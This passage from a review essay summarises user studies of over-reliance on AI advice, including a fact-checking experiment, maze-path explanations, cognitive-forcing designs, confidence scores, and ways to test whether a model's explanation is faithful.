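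*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put the evidence on the same screen as a language model's verdict, so people didn't have to follow links away from the page. The study showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction uses. The model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and people could open the two documents it had used. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

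Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, a far wider gap than in the Theta experiment. The study can't show whether access to the evidence widened the gap, because every participant had access. The claims may also have been easier to judge. Participants could choose "more research" without doing any, whereas a working fact-checker would have had to do the research, including for the 26.6% of right verdicts that people declined to use.

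This experiment also tested empty explanations. A third of the participants read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the model's certainty. The rest read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty, such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty." The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict. But people rated the empty sentence as less helpful, and 83% of those who got it opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. They seem to have noticed that the sentence added nothing and gone to the evidence instead. The informative explanations may have saved readers some work but also led them to check less.

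### Making a check easier or more worthwhile

People might check more often if checking took less effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. They point out that in many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it.

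They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also drew a path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong.

On small mazes, the drawn path made no difference to how many wrong exits people accepted, because they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the path, and their overall accuracy rose, so they weren't just rejecting more advice. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") didn't help at any size, because following them square by square was too much like solving the maze.

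In the version that was easiest to check, the path turned blue after it hit a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. However, software that can colour the illegal part of a path has already detected the mistake, so it could withdraw the answer instead.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it, so the explanation can be useful without being faithful. By contrast, an explanation that cites a loan applicant's debts can't prove that she would have defaulted. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation methods that take much less work to check than the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

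Higher bonuses also helped. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. The researchers' statistical estimates suggest that the drawn path had a considerably larger effect than the bonus.

A designer can also make people think before they see any advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice at once. Others, depending on the design, had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The researchers called these three designs "cognitive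 forcing" and found no significant differences among them. The results below come from 199 people.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Chose the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong choice** | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly helped people resist wrong advice, although they still did much worse on meals with wrong advice than people who had no AI. But it didn't improve their overall results, so they must have done worse when the advice was right. A rough estimate from the averages is that people given right advice chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately, and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. This suggests that, in resisting wrong advice, people also rejected some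 right advice.

The benefits were also uneven. Among people who said they enjoy hard thinking, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements after wrong advice from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share went from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. The people who benefited most trusted and liked these designs less than getting the advice immediately, so a company guided by customer satisfaction would probably remove the designs.

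Because Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs, their results provide little evidence about answering first in particular. That design may have its own drawback if people become attached to their first answer, as Spillner and colleagues suspected their Eurovision participants did.

### Confidence scores and warnings

Showing people a system's certainty can change how often they follow it without improving their decisions. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that high certainty did not indicate a correct verdict. People still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. A real system's certainty may be more informative, but users would need some way of knowing that. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain had no significant effect beyond that of the explanation.

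*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites two similar results. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Bo and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to reduce over-reliance on language models. Over-reliance fell, but appropriate reliance didn't improve.

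A warning about a model's reasons seems to have had a similar effect in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed models. When people saw concept scores, the warning lowered the median ratings of the flawed and the sound model by one point each. With no explanation, it lowered only the sound model's rating. Medians on a five-point scale are a crude measure, but the warning seems to have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at finding the fault. The law students who read misleading summaries of the bail model had also received a warning, and most would still have deployed the model.

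### Checking the reason itself

Most of these aids would not show that the bank's letter about debts was false, even if they helped the loan officer see that the rejection was wrong.

Some aids may even make an explanation seem more faithful than it is. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Two of them thought so because of the citations, and one reasoned that a citation implies the information came from that source. Four others thought so because the text went step by step. Everyone who firmly rejected the idea knew a lot about language models. The researchers think users can hardly judge faithfulness without access to the model's internals.

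For some models, though, being able to change an input would be enough access. If the bank let the loan officer edit the application and run the model again, she could test the letter herself, as an auditor would, and find that changing the debts hardly moves the score. This serves the same purpose as comparing two applicants who differ in one respect, but she doesn't have to find them.

Two of the earlier studies gave people tools of this kind, but neither tested whether the tools helped people spot false explanations. Chromik and colleagues let people invent borrowers but showed them only genuine explanations, and only six law students could explore Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model. A fair test would mix genuine and false explanations and let only half of the participants edit the inputs.

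A displayed fidelity score would save the officer this work if she used it properly, but the doctors who judged X-ray models still gave credit for a well-placed highlight with a very low score. Paying people more can't make up for missing evidence either. Levy and colleagues offered a bonus for tracing a model's reasoning, and people still scored barely above chance. The study had no comparison group without the bonus, so it may have helped a little.

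Training is more promising if it shows people what the model actually does. Baer and colleagues included such training in an experiment with an invented AI that sorted graphs into two classes. A heat map on each graph marked the stretch of time that had supposedly decided the class. This stretch overlapped with the real one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted the AI's classification for 20 graphs and saw the correct answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Someone whose heat maps kept marking the wrong stretch could notice this during the first 20 graphs, because her predictions would keep failing. But every group got feedback, so the experiment measures the effect of the heat maps' correctness, not of the training. Measuring the effect of training would require a second set of groups who see the same 20 graphs without learning the AI's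 classifications.
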